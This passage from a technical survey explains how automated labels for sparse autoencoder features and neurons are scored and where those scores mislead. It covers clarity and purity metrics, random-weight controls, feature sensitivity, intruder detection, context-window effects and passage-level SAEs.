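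Clarity and responsiveness share a formula. Let $q$ be the share of pairs, each with one passage that fits the label and one that doesn't, in which the fitting passage has the higher activation. Then

$$G = |\,2q - 1\,|$$

For clarity, the fitting passages are the written ones and the others are random natural text. For responsiveness, both kinds are natural. Purity is the average precision, calculated by going down the list of natural passages from the highest activation to the lowest:

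$$AP = \sum_j (r_j - r_{j-1})\,p_j$$

Here $p_j$ is the share of the first $j$ passages that fit the label, and $r_j$ is the share of all fitting passages that are among those $j$. The feature is the classifier and the label is the truth, the reverse of the usual arrangement. Low purity means that strong activations often fall on text that doesn't fit the label. When the label is the classifier, this counts as low recall.

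Suppose that, of five passages, those with the highest, second-highest and fourth-highest activations fit the label. In five of the six possible pairs, the fitting passage has the higher activation, so responsiveness is 0.67. Precision is 1, 1 and 0.75 at the three fitting passages, so purity is 0.92. Because $G$ uses an absolute value, a label that fits exactly the text where the feature is off would get a responsiveness of 1. Puri and colleagues chose the absolute value because neurons can represent a concept with negative values, but SAE features can't, so for SAEs it is safer to check purity as well.

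Puri and colleagues describe four cases:

| Feature and label | Result | Fault |
|---|---|---|
| Responds to "under someone's belt"; the label is about belts | Low clarity, high responsiveness and purity | Label not specific enough |
| Responds strongly to "each", but also to many unrelated words | Lower clarity and purity | Feature has no single meaning |
| Has several meanings; the label gives the main one | Low purity | Feature is polysemantic |
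| The label is much too broad | Low responsiveness and purity | Label |

The belt feature has the same problem as the "stop" example. When a model writes text about belts, it writes about clothing, so the feature stays off and clarity is low. The label scores well on natural text because a passage with "three wins under his belt" does mention a belt, and the sample has few passages about leather belts, which would count against the label. Responsiveness and purity therefore share the bias of detection with random passages, and clarity reveals it.

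Low purity alone doesn't show whether the problem lies in the label or the feature. FADE allows a feature to have several unrelated meanings as long as its label lists them all, so a longer label could fix the third case. The practical test is to write a better label and score it again. When Puri and colleagues did this for an SAE with 16,000 features, average purity rose from 0.60 with Neuronpedia's labels to 0.69 with their own, and responsiveness rose from 0.67 to 0.78. The labels accounted for at least that part of the shortfall. Boggust and colleagues later used the same measures to compare semantic regexes with prose. FADE also has a faithfulness measure, which, like Paulo and colleagues' intervention score, covers the feature's effect on the model's output.

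Puri and colleagues also checked labels that an earlier project had written for neurons of Llama 3.1 8B with an explainer trained to get high simulation scores. Many labels with high simulation scores had low purity. Labels in the top 10% by simulation score were only slightly better than average on clarity and responsiveness, and worse than average on purity. Training the explainer on simulation scores apparently raised those scores without making the labels describe the neurons much better.

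For Gemma 2 2B, SAE features scored higher than neurons on average responsiveness (0.78 to 0.74) and purity (0.69 to 0.61), but lower on clarity (0.57 to 0.67). The clarity gap came largely from a group of SAE features with low clarity but fairly good responsiveness and purity. Like the belt feature, they seem to have a consistent meaning that the label only approximates. A low clarity score for such a feature is a reason to rewrite the label before giving up on the feature.

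## What a high score does not show

A high score shows that a label predicts when a feature is on in the test passages. Readers often infer more from it, in particular that the subject model learned the concept in the label. Researchers can test such a conclusion with a control, in which they remove the supposed cause of the high score, such as everything the model learned in training, and repeat the whole procedure. If the scores hardly change, they were not evidence for the conclusion.

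### Subject models that have learned nothing

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, ran this control on Pythia, a family of open language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared five versions of each model:

- the trained model
- a model with random weights, drawn so that each weight matrix kept its original mean and variance
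- a model with random weights but the original token embeddings
- the model before its first training step
- the trained model with fresh random numbers in place of the embedding every time a token appeared

In the last version, two occurrences of "stop" have nothing in common at the input, so no label should work. Heap and colleagues trained new SAEs on every version, had Llama 3.1 70B label 100 features from each SAE, and scored the labels with fuzzing.

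For the largest model, the trained version and the three random versions had overlapping scores. Only the version with random embeddings scored close to chance. For the smallest model, the random versions scored lower than the trained one, which fits an earlier finding by Bricken and colleagues that label scores could distinguish a trained one-layer model from a random one.

A random model knows nothing about language, but the text it reads already has structure, and random weights don't destroy it. Suppose the input at a token is $x = Dz$, where $z$ is a sparse list of the things present and the columns of $D$ are their directions. A random matrix $W$ turns this into

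$$Wx = (WD)\,z$$

The directions have changed, but $z$ is the same sparse list, and an SAE can still search for it. Real models also contain nonlinear steps, which sometimes made the data look even sparser in experiments with small random networks. Heap and colleagues leave open which of the two effects explains their results.

The features from the random models mostly respond to single words. In the untrained 6.9-billion-parameter model, one feature is most active on "trainers", another on "papers" and another on "Fest", as in "Comic Fest". A label that names the word can be perfectly accurate and deserve its high score, but the score isn't evidence that the model has learned anything. The labels can also make the features sound more impressive than they are. In a model with random weights, the explainer labelled one feature "Adjectives describing size", although the active word in all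 its top examples was "small".

To measure this difference, Heap and colleagues calculated how widely each feature's activation is spread over different tokens. If $p_t$ is the share of the feature's total activation that falls on token $t$ in its top examples, the entropy is

$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log p_t$$

The entropy of a feature's activations across tokens is zero if the feature is active on only one token and $\log k$ if it is equally active on $k$ tokens. Entropy rose from the early layers to the late ones in the trained models, but not in the random ones. The trained model had features with both high entropy and a good label score, whereas in the random models scores tended to fall as entropy rose. The trained model therefore has features that the random ones lack, but an average score does not distinguish them from the single-word features.

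Entropy is only a rough guide to how abstract a feature is, since the features from the random embeddings had high entropy but meant nothing. The experiments also cover one family of models and one explainer. Heap and colleagues don't claim that SAEs fail to find learned features in trained models. We should also expect some overlap, because a trained model has to represent individual words too.

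### SAEs with random parts

Paulo and colleagues ran the opposite control, keeping the trained subject model but using an SAE with random weights. The median fuzzing score was 0.55, compared with 0.76 for the trained SAE and 0.51 for random labels. The median detection score was similarly low, at 0.54. An explainer evidently can't find a good label for just any set of passages.

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* tests SAEs that are partly random and partly trained. The frozen-encoder version gives each feature a random encoder direction and trains only the decoder and the threshold above which the feature is on. The soft-frozen-decoder version trains the encoder normally but keeps each decoder direction close to its random starting point, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.8. For each SAE, GPT-4o mini labelled 200 features, then used each label to judge which of 100 passages activated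 the feature. Half of the passages did, and the other half were random passages that did not.

| Control | Subject model | SAE encoder | SAE decoder | Label scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained SAE | Trained | Random | Random | 0.55, against 0.76 for a trained SAE |
| Frozen encoder | Trained | Random directions | Trained | About 30% of features above 0.7 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | Trained | Trained | Near its random start | 0.88, against 0.90 for a trained SAE |
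| Random transformer | Random | Trained | Trained | Close to the trained model's, for large models |
| Random embeddings | Trained | Trained | Trained | Close to guessing |

The rows use different tests and models, so only the comparisons within a row are exact. The rows still show fairly clearly that scores are high when the encoder has been trained on activity that contains regularities from the text, and low when either the trained encoder or the regularities are missing. This is why Paulo and colleagues' finding that training the SAE matters to the score doesn't contradict Heap and colleagues' finding that training the subject model may not matter.

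The soft-frozen result is less damaging than it sounds, because the decoder can still learn a lot. A cosine similarity of 0.8 allows training to turn a decoder direction by up to 37 degrees. If it turns that far towards some useful direction, its cosine similarity with that direction is about 0.6, while a random vector in Gemma 2 2B's 2,304 dimensions would typically have about 0.02. More importantly, label scores depend only on when a feature is on, which the encoder determines. Freezing the encoder is therefore the harder test for labels, and scores did drop in that test.

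*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* presents its findings as a criticism of the usual tests, not a verdict on SAEs. Its label scores come from a single run, and the abstract gives 0.87 instead of 0.88. On other measures, repeated three times, fully trained SAEs often did better. They reconstructed the model's activity significantly better in all 30 comparisons and were significantly better at finding known concepts with a single feature in 21 of 30.

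The same paper also reports an experiment on artificial data whose true features are known. Each data point was a sum of about 20 active features out of 3,200, some common and some very rare. Four types of SAE each explained about 71 percent of the variance, but three recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the true features, nearly all common ones. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43 percent. An SAE can therefore reconstruct its input fairly well using features other than those that produced it, and good labels for those features would not reveal this.

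### Clear labels on features that often stay silent

A label may correctly describe every passage that activates a feature even though the feature stays off in many other passages of the same kind, and checking only the activating passages will miss this. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* tests for it by having GPT-4.1 mini read 15 activating examples of a feature and write ten new texts like them. Sensitivity is the share of the new texts that activate the feature. It is calculated the same way as the generation score, but the model is not given a label, so a bad label can't lower the result. In early trials, adding an automatic label to the prompt made the new texts less likely to activate the feature, apparently because some labels were too general.

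The main test used an SAE with a million features for Gemma 2 2B. Of 1,347 features whose labels scored at least 0.9, 82 (about 6 percent) had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, and 23 (about 2 percent) had 0.2 or less. Most features with high-scoring labels were therefore reliable, but the label score didn't identify the exceptions. Across all the features in the test, the correlation between label score and sensitivity was only 0.24.

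To check whether the new texts resembled a feature's activating examples, annotators compared the two without knowing where the texts came from. They rated 79 percent of the new texts that had failed to activate the feature as indistinguishable from the examples, compared with 83 percent of texts that did activate it. Still, for three of the eight features with a label score above 0.9 and a sensitivity of zero, the new texts may have failed because the important word came right at the start.

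A feature can stay off on text that fits its label, and one known reason is feature absorption. Suppose an SAE has a feature for mathematics and a narrower one for algebra. Algebra is always mathematics, so the SAE can use one fewer active feature by including the mathematics direction in the algebra feature and leaving the mathematics feature off. The mathematics feature then activates on geometry and statistics but not on algebra. The passages that activate it are all about mathematics, so the explainer writes "mathematics". A detection test with random inactive passages will rarely include algebra, so the label gets a high score.

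Wider SAEs have a greater number of narrow features that can take over in this way, and their features are less sensitive on average. Average sensitivity was 0.92 to 0.94 for SAEs with 65,000 features and 0.85 to 0.87 for those with a million. In the widest SAEs, about one new text in seven failed to activate the feature. Sensitivity also fell with width in seven types of SAE in a separate set of smaller ones. In the larger SAEs, the decline remained after adjusting for how often features activate. This complicates the finding by Paulo and colleagues that labels for larger SAEs score higher, since a narrower feature is also less likely to activate on everything its label suggests.

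These averages exclude 51 percent of the features at the smallest width and 79 percent at the largest. The method scores only features that activate at least 15 times in two million tokens, and it drops those that often stop activating when their own examples are shortened to about 20 tokens. The results therefore describe mainly common features that depend on nearby text. Ten texts are also too few to judge one feature precisely. A feature that activates on half of all similar texts could easily score anywhere from 0.2 to 0.8. A hundred texts would narrow that range to about 0.4 to 0.6, and are worth using for a feature that matters, such as one that a monitor uses to detect harmful requests.

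### Measuring interpretability without an explanation

Sensitivity is measured without labels, to test the feature itself. Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations*, go further and argue that a feature should not need a label to count as interpretable. They call a feature interpretable if a person can distinguish passages that activate it from passages that don't, even if the person can't say how. The usual pipeline tests recognising a pattern and describing it together, but a person may be able to do only the first, just as most people can recognise a friend's voice on the telephone but couldn't describe it well enough for a stranger to pick it out.

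Paulo and Belrose's first method is intruder detection. A person or a language model sees five passages of 32 tokens, four of which activate the feature, and has to find the intruder, the one that doesn't. The active tokens are marked in the four passages, and random tokens are marked in the intruder. Guessing would be right 20 percent of the time. Paulo and Belrose did the task themselves for 105 features of SmolLM2, a small language model, and were right 64 percent of the time on average. They scored above 80 percent on a third of the features and below 30 percent on one in seven. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores for the same features had a correlation of 0.83 with theirs.

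The second method, example embedding, is much cheaper. It works like embedding similarity, but with active passages in place of the label. It checks whether an active passage $q^+$ is closer to other active passages $e_i^+$ than to inactive ones $e_i^-$:

$$\Delta^+ = \frac{1}{N}\Bigl(\sum_i \cos(q^+, e_i^+) - \sum_i \cos(q^+, e_i^-)\Bigr)$$

It does the reverse for an inactive passage. The score is an AUROC based on these differences. The table shows how closely the methods agree with each other and with the two main tests of labels.

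| | Intruder detection by people | Fuzzing | Detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intruder detection by people | | 0.77 | 0.48 |
| Intruder detection by a language model | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.56 |
| Example embedding | 0.78 | 0.87 | 0.52 |

The high agreement between example embedding and fuzzing comes partly from how Paulo and Belrose built the method. The embedding model did poorly at first, so they trained it further on about 300 features from another model, all of which had scored above 0.7 on both fuzzing and detection. The correlation with fuzzing was 0.50 before this training and 0.87 after. Example embedding may therefore work less well for features that are recognisable but hard to put into words, which the new definition was meant to include.

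It is still unclear how common such features are. Fuzzing depends on a written label, yet its scores agreed with people's intruder scores as well as the language model's own intruder scores did. Putting the pattern into words therefore doesn't seem to have lost much for most of the features tested. Detection scores agreed less well, but detection also differs from the intruder task because it doesn't mark any tokens. A more direct test would count the features that people recognise reliably but that neither people nor automatic explainers can label well. The experts whose labels scored below automatic ones in an earlier experiment may have understood some features better than they could describe them.

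Intruder detection can also show whether a feature means the same thing at different strengths. Paulo and Belrose gave Llama 3.1 70B five passages that all activated one feature, with one passage, the intruder, at a different strength from the rest. The model picked out a very weak activation among very strong ones 51 percent of the time, but a very strong one among weak ones only about 13 percent of the time, which is worse than the 20 percent expected from guessing. If most features were simply on or off for a single concept, both figures would be close to 20 percent, so most features can't work that way.

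Leaving out the explanation removes one source of error, but the other problems in this section remain. The intruder comes from passages that activate other features, so it is usually about something else. For the invented "stop" feature, a person could find the intruder by looking for the passage without "stop" and never notice the negation. The intruder would probably be easy to find for the untrained model's "trainers" feature too, since the other four passages would have the same word marked. The task also uses only existing activations, so it can't reveal when a feature fails to activate on similar text.

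### Whether labels help people do something

A label can also be accurate but useless. Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested usefulness directly in *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a language model, Qwen3-235B, to play Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players negotiate and fight for territory. To find out how its behaviour changed, they ran the game transcripts through a different model, Gemma 3 27B, and recorded the activations of an SAE with 262,000 features. A feature that became more active during Qwen's training gave them a hypothesis, such as "the player asks more questions to gather intelligence".

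Many features were too narrow to be informative on their own, so a language model grouped those with similar labels. One group of four features, including "empire" and "royal titles", described a habit of speaking like Napoleon. To test the hypotheses, Yan and colleagues showed a language model two 250-token excerpts, one from early in training and one from late, and asked it which came first. A hypothesis passed if it made the answers significantly more accurate.

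| Source of the hypothesis | Passed the test | Helpful, according to experts | Clear, according to experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups of features | 26 of 29 (90%) | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| Single features | 9 of 20 (45%) | 0.63 | 0.72 |
| Summaries of the transcripts by language models | 3 of 14 (21%) | 0.90 | 0.86 |

The three experts had helped build the training environment. They rated the summaries highest, but the summaries did worst in the test. This may be partly because summaries describe strategies over a whole game, which are hard to see in 250 tokens. Even so, an explanation can clearly seem plausible to an expert without being useful for a task.

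Grouping should help because each feature covers only part of a behaviour. If the features for "empire" and "royal titles" each fail to activate on many relevant passages, the group can still cover most of them. But the comparison isn't quite fair, because before forming the groups, Yan and colleagues removed features that a language model had rated as uninteresting, and some of the advantage may come from that selection. The count for single features is also hard to verify, since none of the three single-feature examples listed in the paper reached significance.

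The test also favours hypotheses that come from features. One of the two excerpts came from passages where the feature was active, at the stage of training the hypothesis predicted. A judge who had read "imperial language increases" could pass just by picking the excerpt with imperial language as the later one. Passing therefore shows that the label helps a reader recognise the text, but is weak evidence that the behaviour became more common.

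People had more trouble than the language model. In a second study with 32 participants, 7 of 12 hypotheses from groups and 1 of 6 from summaries improved accuracy. The hypothesis about imperial role-play raised accuracy by 35 percentage points. One about foreign languages lowered it by 28, partly because some pairs of excerpts contained no foreign language. Each hypothesis received only about 15 responses, so the individual figures are very uncertain.

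Yan and colleagues also added ten hypotheses from groups to the instructions of an untrained player, whose average score rose from 38.2 to 43.7. They report a p-value of 0.006, but the published means and standard deviations give about 0.06 for ten games in each condition. The result is promising, but it can't show which of the ten hypotheses helped.

Single features did prove useful where the researchers could check them by other means. Two features pointed to duplicate messages, which earned the player a small reward, and duplicate diary entries, which earned nothing. A simple text search confirmed that both kinds of duplicate had become more common. Another feature, for the command that ends a phase of the game, distinguished a successful training run from a failed one three steps before their rewards diverged.

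All of these features come from Gemma, which only processed the transcripts. They describe the text Qwen generated, and they would be just as useful if Qwen represented none of these behaviours in the same way. A label can therefore pass a test of usefulness without being evidence about the internal representations of the model that generated the text.

### What the controls would have to show

The control that a reader should ask for depends on the conclusion:

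| Conclusion | Comparison | Result needed |
|---|---|---|
| The SAE's training found the pattern | An SAE with a random encoder on the same subject model | Clearly lower scores for the random encoder |
| The subject model learned the pattern | The same kind of SAE on a model with random weights | Clearly lower scores for comparable features of the random model |
| The feature is on whenever the concept is present | New texts that resemble the activating examples | Nearly all of them activate the feature |
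| The pattern is recognisable, whatever the label | Intruder detection with similar but inactive passages | People do much better than guessing |
| The label helps with a task | The same task with no label and with another feature's label | The right label gives the best results |

Both sides of each comparison need the same explainer, scorer, text and number of passages.

Comparing average scores between a trained model and a random one is not enough to show that a particular feature reflects something the model learned. Suppose that 40 of 100 features score above 0.9 in the trained model and 30 of 100 do in the random one. Learning may then be responsible for only about ten of the 40, so a score above 0.9 is weak evidence that any one of them was learned. If the researcher counts only features that are active on many different tokens, the figures might be 15 and 2. A high score for one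 of those 15 features would be much better evidence that the model learned something.

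## Features that depend on text outside the window shown

Explainers and scorers read short passages, but a feature's activation can depend on text that comes much earlier. Another invented feature is active on the word "bank" only if the text has already mentioned a river. If the river appears 90 tokens before "we finally reached the bank", an explainer shown only 32 tokens cannot see the mention. It will probably explain the feature as "the word 'bank'", which wrongly includes uses of the word for a financial institution.

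### Where the text gets cut

A labelling pipeline cuts text three times, for the subject model, the explainer and the scorer. Each cut hides different information, but papers use "context length" for any of the three, so they are easy to confuse.

The subject model reads the corpus in batches, and at each token it can use only the earlier tokens in the same batch. Suppose a feature is on at "bank" only when the earlier text mentions a river. If the river is in the previous batch, the feature stays off, and the pipeline records this "bank" as an inactive example, which no explainer can correct afterwards. In a batch of $B$ tokens, a feature that needs at least $L$ earlier tokens can be on at only $B - L$ positions. If $L$ is 200, that is 22 percent of a batch of 256 tokens and 80 percent of a batch of 1,024.

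Paulo and colleagues found that 15 percent of the features in the large Gemma 2 9B SAE never activated on batches of 256 tokens. The share fell to 5 percent with batches of 1,024 tokens, the length used to train the SAE. If the longer batches also contained more text in total, that would explain part of the drop. Switching to the Pile had reduced the share to 1 percent even with 256-token batches, so nearly all the features can activate with no more than 256 tokens of context, although some may activate less often than they would in full documents.

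Cutting off earlier text is a more serious problem if it also happens during SAE training. Gao and colleagues used a context length of 64 tokens in all their experiments, so their SAEs could not learn a feature that needs a hundred earlier tokens. They list this as a limitation because GPT-4's most interesting behaviour may only appear in longer contexts.

When the explainer is given only a short passage, the text that caused a feature to activate may be missing, even though the recorded activation is correct. The usable context is also shorter than the full passage. In the 32-token passages of Paulo and colleagues, the active token can be in any position. If every position is equally likely, only about 15 tokens come before it on average. If a feature activates on "bank" because of the word "river" 20 tokens earlier, only 12 of the 32 possible passages include "river".

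A short scorer window can make a correct label look wrong. Suppose a feature is active on "bank" after a mention of a river, and its label says so, but the river is mentioned only before the window begins. A scorer that applies the label correctly will answer that the feature is off.

### Why longer windows barely changed the scores

Paulo and colleagues expected their pipeline to miss features that are active over longer contexts, and left these for future work. When they tried slightly different window lengths, the median fuzzing score stayed between 0.74 and 0.76, and embedding similarity between 0.65 and 0.70. The scores would probably have been much the same even if a fair number of features depended on distant text, so they are weak evidence that few do.

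The table shows what should happen to the "bank" feature in a detection test whose inactive passages contain other uses of "bank".

| Explainer sees the river | Scorer sees the river | Label | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | The word "bank" | Low |
| No | Yes | The word "bank" | Low |
| Yes | No | "Bank" after a mention of a river | Low |
| Yes | Yes | "Bank" after a mention of a river | High |

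A longer explainer window helps only if the scorer's window is also long enough. Paulo and colleagues' scorer prompts use solved examples that are fragments of 10 to 14 words, which are unlikely to include a distant cause of the activation. Their inactive passages were also random, so the label "the word 'bank'" would already score well, and a longer window could hardly improve the score.

The median is also a poor way to detect a small group of features. With fuzzing scores this spread out, if one feature in twenty rose from below the median to well above it, the median would increase by only about 0.02, which is as large as the differences between the window lengths.

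A more informative experiment would select features that lose most of their activation without the earlier text, then vary the two windows separately. Its inactive passages would end with the same few words as the active ones but have different text before them.

### Activation against context length

To measure how much text a feature needs, a program can delete context from the left, one token at a time, and plot the activation. Let $A(n)$ be the activation on a chosen token when the subject model reads only the last $n$ tokens, including that one. A feature for a single word reaches full activation at $n = 1$. The "bank" feature stays near zero until the last $n$ tokens include the mention of the river, then jumps.

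*Black-box language model explanation by context length probing* (Cífka and Liutkus, 2022) used the same idea to track a model's predictions as the available context grew. Foote and colleagues applied it to neurons, as part of the trimming step in N2G. They called the resulting curve an activation trajectory and averaged it over 100 neurons in each layer of their six-layer model. The curves were steep in the early layers and flatter in later ones, so neurons there need more context on average.

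Their other evidence for this trend is weaker. The recall of the 5-gram lookup doubled between layer 0 and layer 5. Foote and colleagues attribute this to later neurons depending on longer and more specific context, but the passages that activate those neurons most strongly could also contain more repeated boilerplate. *Tokenized SAEs* reports a similar but modest shift for SAE features in GPT-2, from one-token patterns in early layers to two-token patterns in later ones.

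The average curves are smooth, but the curve of a single neuron usually has jumps. One neuron in layer 4 needs the five tokens of "category: reptiles" just before the active token. It also responds to "idae", the end of scientific names such as "Gekkonidae", further back in the text. The distance to "idae" varies between passages, so the activation jumps at different context lengths. A 32-token window would include "idae" in some passages and not in others, so an explainer might treat it as a coincidence.

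SAE features can behave in the same way. *From Input to Output* (2026) describes one that stayed at zero in a scan of short texts until the context included the word "Despite". Similarly, a feature in an image model can be active on one part of a picture because of something in another part. *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* (2025) checked the first 100 features in each layer by hand and found few of this kind before layer 9 but about 14 percent in layer 22. That figure doesn't carry over to language models, but it is a reason not to assume that long-range features are negligible.

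Deleting text also moves the active token closer to the start of the input, where a model's internal activity can be unusual. Replacing the earlier text with unrelated text of the same length helps check for this effect. If deleting the text lowers the activation but replacing it doesn't, the feature depends on position or on the amount of text, and the label shouldn't mention what the text was about.

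### Choosing a window for each feature

The curves lead to a simple procedure:

1. Take about 20 activating passages from across the range of strengths, each with as much earlier text as the SAE saw in training.
2. For each passage, measure $A(n)$ at $n$ = 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, up to the full length.
3. Find the smallest of these lengths from which the activation stays at 80 percent of its full value or higher.
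4. Choose a window that is long enough for nine passages in ten, and place the active token near its end.

Here are made-up results for three passages that activate the "bank" feature, as shares of the full activation:

| Distance back to the river | n = 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 | 128 | 256 | Window needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 tokens | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 32 |
| 45 tokens | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.93 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 64 |
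| 90 tokens | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 128 |

The feature needs a window of 128 tokens. N2G's threshold of half the activation would show that the feature is still on, but might leave out part of what causes it to activate. The procedure above also requires the activation to stay above the threshold, because a suppressing word further back could lower it again.

If the program doubles the length each time, the subject model processes 2,047 tokens in total for a passage of 1,024 tokens, compared with about 525,000 if the program measures every length. Once the program has narrowed the jump to between 64 and 128 tokens, a few more measurements can locate the exact word.

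Paulo and colleagues kept their windows short because longer ones would have required fewer examples or a more powerful explainer. Current models can easily handle forty passages of 128 tokens, which total 5,120 tokens, compared with 1,280 for forty passages of 32. Only the features that depend on text outside the short window need the longer passages.

The scorer then needs the same window, along with inactive passages that test the distant cause. A program can make these by changing "river" to "street" in the active passages and checking that the feature turns off. The two passages in each pair have the same last 32 tokens, so a scorer given the label "the word 'bank'" can do no better than guessing.

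Some features activate gradually. The activation of a feature for legal writing, for example, might rise over a hundred tokens, with each legal term adding a little. No single earlier word causes the activation, so the label should describe the passage as a whole.

### SAEs that take neighbouring tokens into account

An ordinary SAE processes each token's activity separately, although that activity already contains information from earlier text. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) measures how much of the increase along a feature's direction remains a given number of tokens after the feature activates, where 1 means all of it and 0 means none. Ordinary SAE features persisted in this way, and using their earlier activations improved the reconstruction of later tokens. When an explainer is given a token marked as active, part of that activation may therefore come from earlier text.

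In *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs so that some features vary less from token to token. They set aside a fifth of the features and added a loss term to make these features' activations more similar at adjacent tokens than at tokens from different texts. The resulting features were better than those of ordinary SAEs for identifying the subject of an exam question, and as good or nearly as good for identifying parts of speech.

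Label scores didn't improve, however. On Gemma 2 2B, the new SAE and the two ordinary types it was compared with all averaged 0.83. On Pythia 160M, the new SAE averaged 0.81, and the ordinary types averaged 0.83 and 0.85. As with the single-word features of untrained models, features with equal scores aren't necessarily equally informative.

Bhalla and colleagues also joined four unrelated texts, including a biology question and an encyclopedia article on *Animal Farm*. Some features that became active in one text stayed active after the next had begun. An explainer given only the second text would attribute the activation to something in that text. Any batch that joins separate documents carries this risk, so it is safer to start a new batch with each document.

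*Priors in Time* (2025) identifies a problem that a longer window cannot fix. SAEs normally assume that the number of active features stays about the same throughout a text, but a model can accumulate concepts as it reads. If these outnumber the features the SAE can use at one token, the SAE may miss some of them, leaving no feature to label. The paper's alternative removes the part of a token's activity that is predictable from earlier text and uses sparse features only for the rest. Labels for these features should depend less on distant text.

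### Labelling whole passages

Another approach is to make the passage the unit of explanation. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Token Scale*, trained SAEs on the average activity over a chunk of 32 to 512 tokens. If $x_t$ is the activity at token $t$ of a chunk with $m$ tokens, the SAE receives

$$\mu = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{t=1}^{m} x_t$$

One version, Mean-Chunk, reconstructs this average. Another, Cross-Chunk, predicts the average of a neighbouring chunk from the same document, which favours information that the two chunks share over the exact wording of either. A third does both. The comparison also included two token-level SAEs, an ordinary one and a version of Bhalla and colleagues' design. All five used Qwen3.5-9B, 65,536 features and a billion tokens from the Pile.

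The explainer read complete passages of 128 tokens, with one activation for each passage. The prompt asked for a shared topic, style, intent or similar pattern in at most 30 words, and told the explainer not to look for a trigger token. A scorer then used the label to pick out the active passages among four active and four inactive ones. If $r^+$ is the share of active passages it accepts and $r^-$ the share of inactive passages it rejects, the score is

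$$I = \frac{2\,r^+ r^-}{r^+ + r^-}$$

A label that fits every passage gets 0 on this measure, whereas its balanced accuracy would be 0.5.

Wang and colleagues report better explanations for Cross-Chunk features than for token-level ones, but they used the same prompt for both. That prompt rules out labels about a particular word, including the correct label for the invented "stop" feature. A fairer comparison would also let the explainer name trigger words for the token-level features.

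Their census of features doesn't depend on these labels. For each of 1,000 random features per SAE, a judge model read ten strongly activating passages from different documents and decided whether a surface rule, such as an exact word, a fixed phrase, a name, punctuation or local grammar, was enough to explain them. A feature counted as high-level if a single concept fitted at least six passages and no surface rule was sufficient. This was true of 34.8 percent of Mean-Chunk features, 17.2 percent of features in the ordinary SAE and 16.8 percent in the version of Bhalla and colleagues' design. With 1,000 features each, Mean-Chunk's advantage is far too large to be chance. But the judge saw only passages where the feature was active, so it couldn't check whether a surface rule also fits text where the feature is off.

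Wang and colleagues also looked for features that detect backtracking, where someone gives up a plan and tries another. They chose one feature from each SAE and set its threshold so that the feature fired on at most 5 percent of ordinary documents. Then they had a model write new backtracking passages without cue words such as "wait". The Mean-Chunk feature detected 66 percent of these passages, while the token-level features detected less than 5 percent, no more than the threshold allows for ordinary documents.

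That gap overstates the general advantage of chunks, because the rewriting also removed words on which the token-level features had been active and so targeted those features' weaknesses. On the original passages, the SAE based on Bhalla and colleagues' design had the highest recall, averaged over five types of reasoning. The results also depended on the scoring unit. When Wang and colleagues averaged the ordinary SAE's activations over 128-token chunks, its recall on the original backtracking passages fell by 31 percentage points, but it correctly rejected 24 points more of the passages that had cue words without any backtracking.

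Chunks solve only part of the window problem. Each chunk goes through the subject model separately, so the mention of the river still has to be in the same chunk as "bank". Averaging also dilutes anything that happens at a single token. A direction that adds 8 to the activity at one token adds only 0.06 to the average over 128. Chunk-level features therefore suit subjects, styles and kinds of reasoning that run through a passage, but not precise patterns that depend on distant text.

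*Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (Der, Kamath and Thompson, 2026) averages over a whole turn in a conversation and uses Claude to label each feature from its top 25 turns. One turn stated that 95 is the highest number below 100 without the digit 9, though the right answer is 88. The active features included one labelled "Incorrect answers to digit-exclusion number puzzles", while a token-level SAE had features for digits and numerical reasoning but none for the error. Der and colleagues chose this example by hand to illustrate the contrast. The feature may respond to the puzzle rather than the mistake, which could be tested by using correct answers to the same puzzles as hard negatives.

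In their larger comparison, a judge preferred the turn-averaged labels to the token-level ones as a description of the whole turn 80 percent of the time. But when the judge had to use the labels to pick the right turn out of ten, it succeeded 95 percent of the time with the token-level labels and 74 percent with the turn-averaged ones. The token-level labels in both tests came from the features with the highest single activations, which tend to pick out distinctive details.

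*Step-Level Sparse Autoencoder for Reasoning Process Interpretation* (2026) uses an encoder that reads each step of a chain of reasoning together with all the steps before it, which keeps the context that is lost when text is split into separate chunks. Its features describe what the new step adds. An explainer for such features would also need to see the earlier steps, because the same sentence can be a new idea in one solution and a repetition in another.

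## Telling word-level patterns from concepts

Even when an explainer is given all the relevant text, it can misidentify what the passages have in common. A feature that is active on "forever" may respond to the word itself or to the idea of lasting for all time, and most passages fit both descriptions. Telling the two apart requires passages that fit only one, such as "The queue took forever" (the word) or "Their love would never end" (the idea).

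### Two ways to be right and two ways to be wrong

| | Label names a word | Label names a concept |
|---|---|---|
| Feature tracks a word | Correct | Too much meaning |
| Feature tracks a concept | Too little meaning | Correct |

A label that names a concept has low precision if the feature responds only to a particular word. If the feature is active only on "forever", the label "eternal things" wrongly covers passages with "eternal" and "everlasting". This usually happens because every passage given to the explainer contains the same word, and the explainer describes the word's meaning. The fix is to include passages with related words as hard negatives, both in the explainer's input and in the test.

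A label that names a specific word when the feature responds to a concept has low recall, because it misses other ways of expressing the concept. *Discovering Cross-Language Reasoning Invariance in LLMs with Geometry-Invariant Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a feature that is active on the verb that introduces the answer to a problem: "is" in English, "ist" in German and "es" in Spanish. An explainer given only English text could easily label it "the word 'is'". The remedy is to give the explainer more varied text, including other wordings and other languages. A detection test can reveal this error only if its active passages are more varied than the ones the explainer saw.

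### Labels with too much meaning

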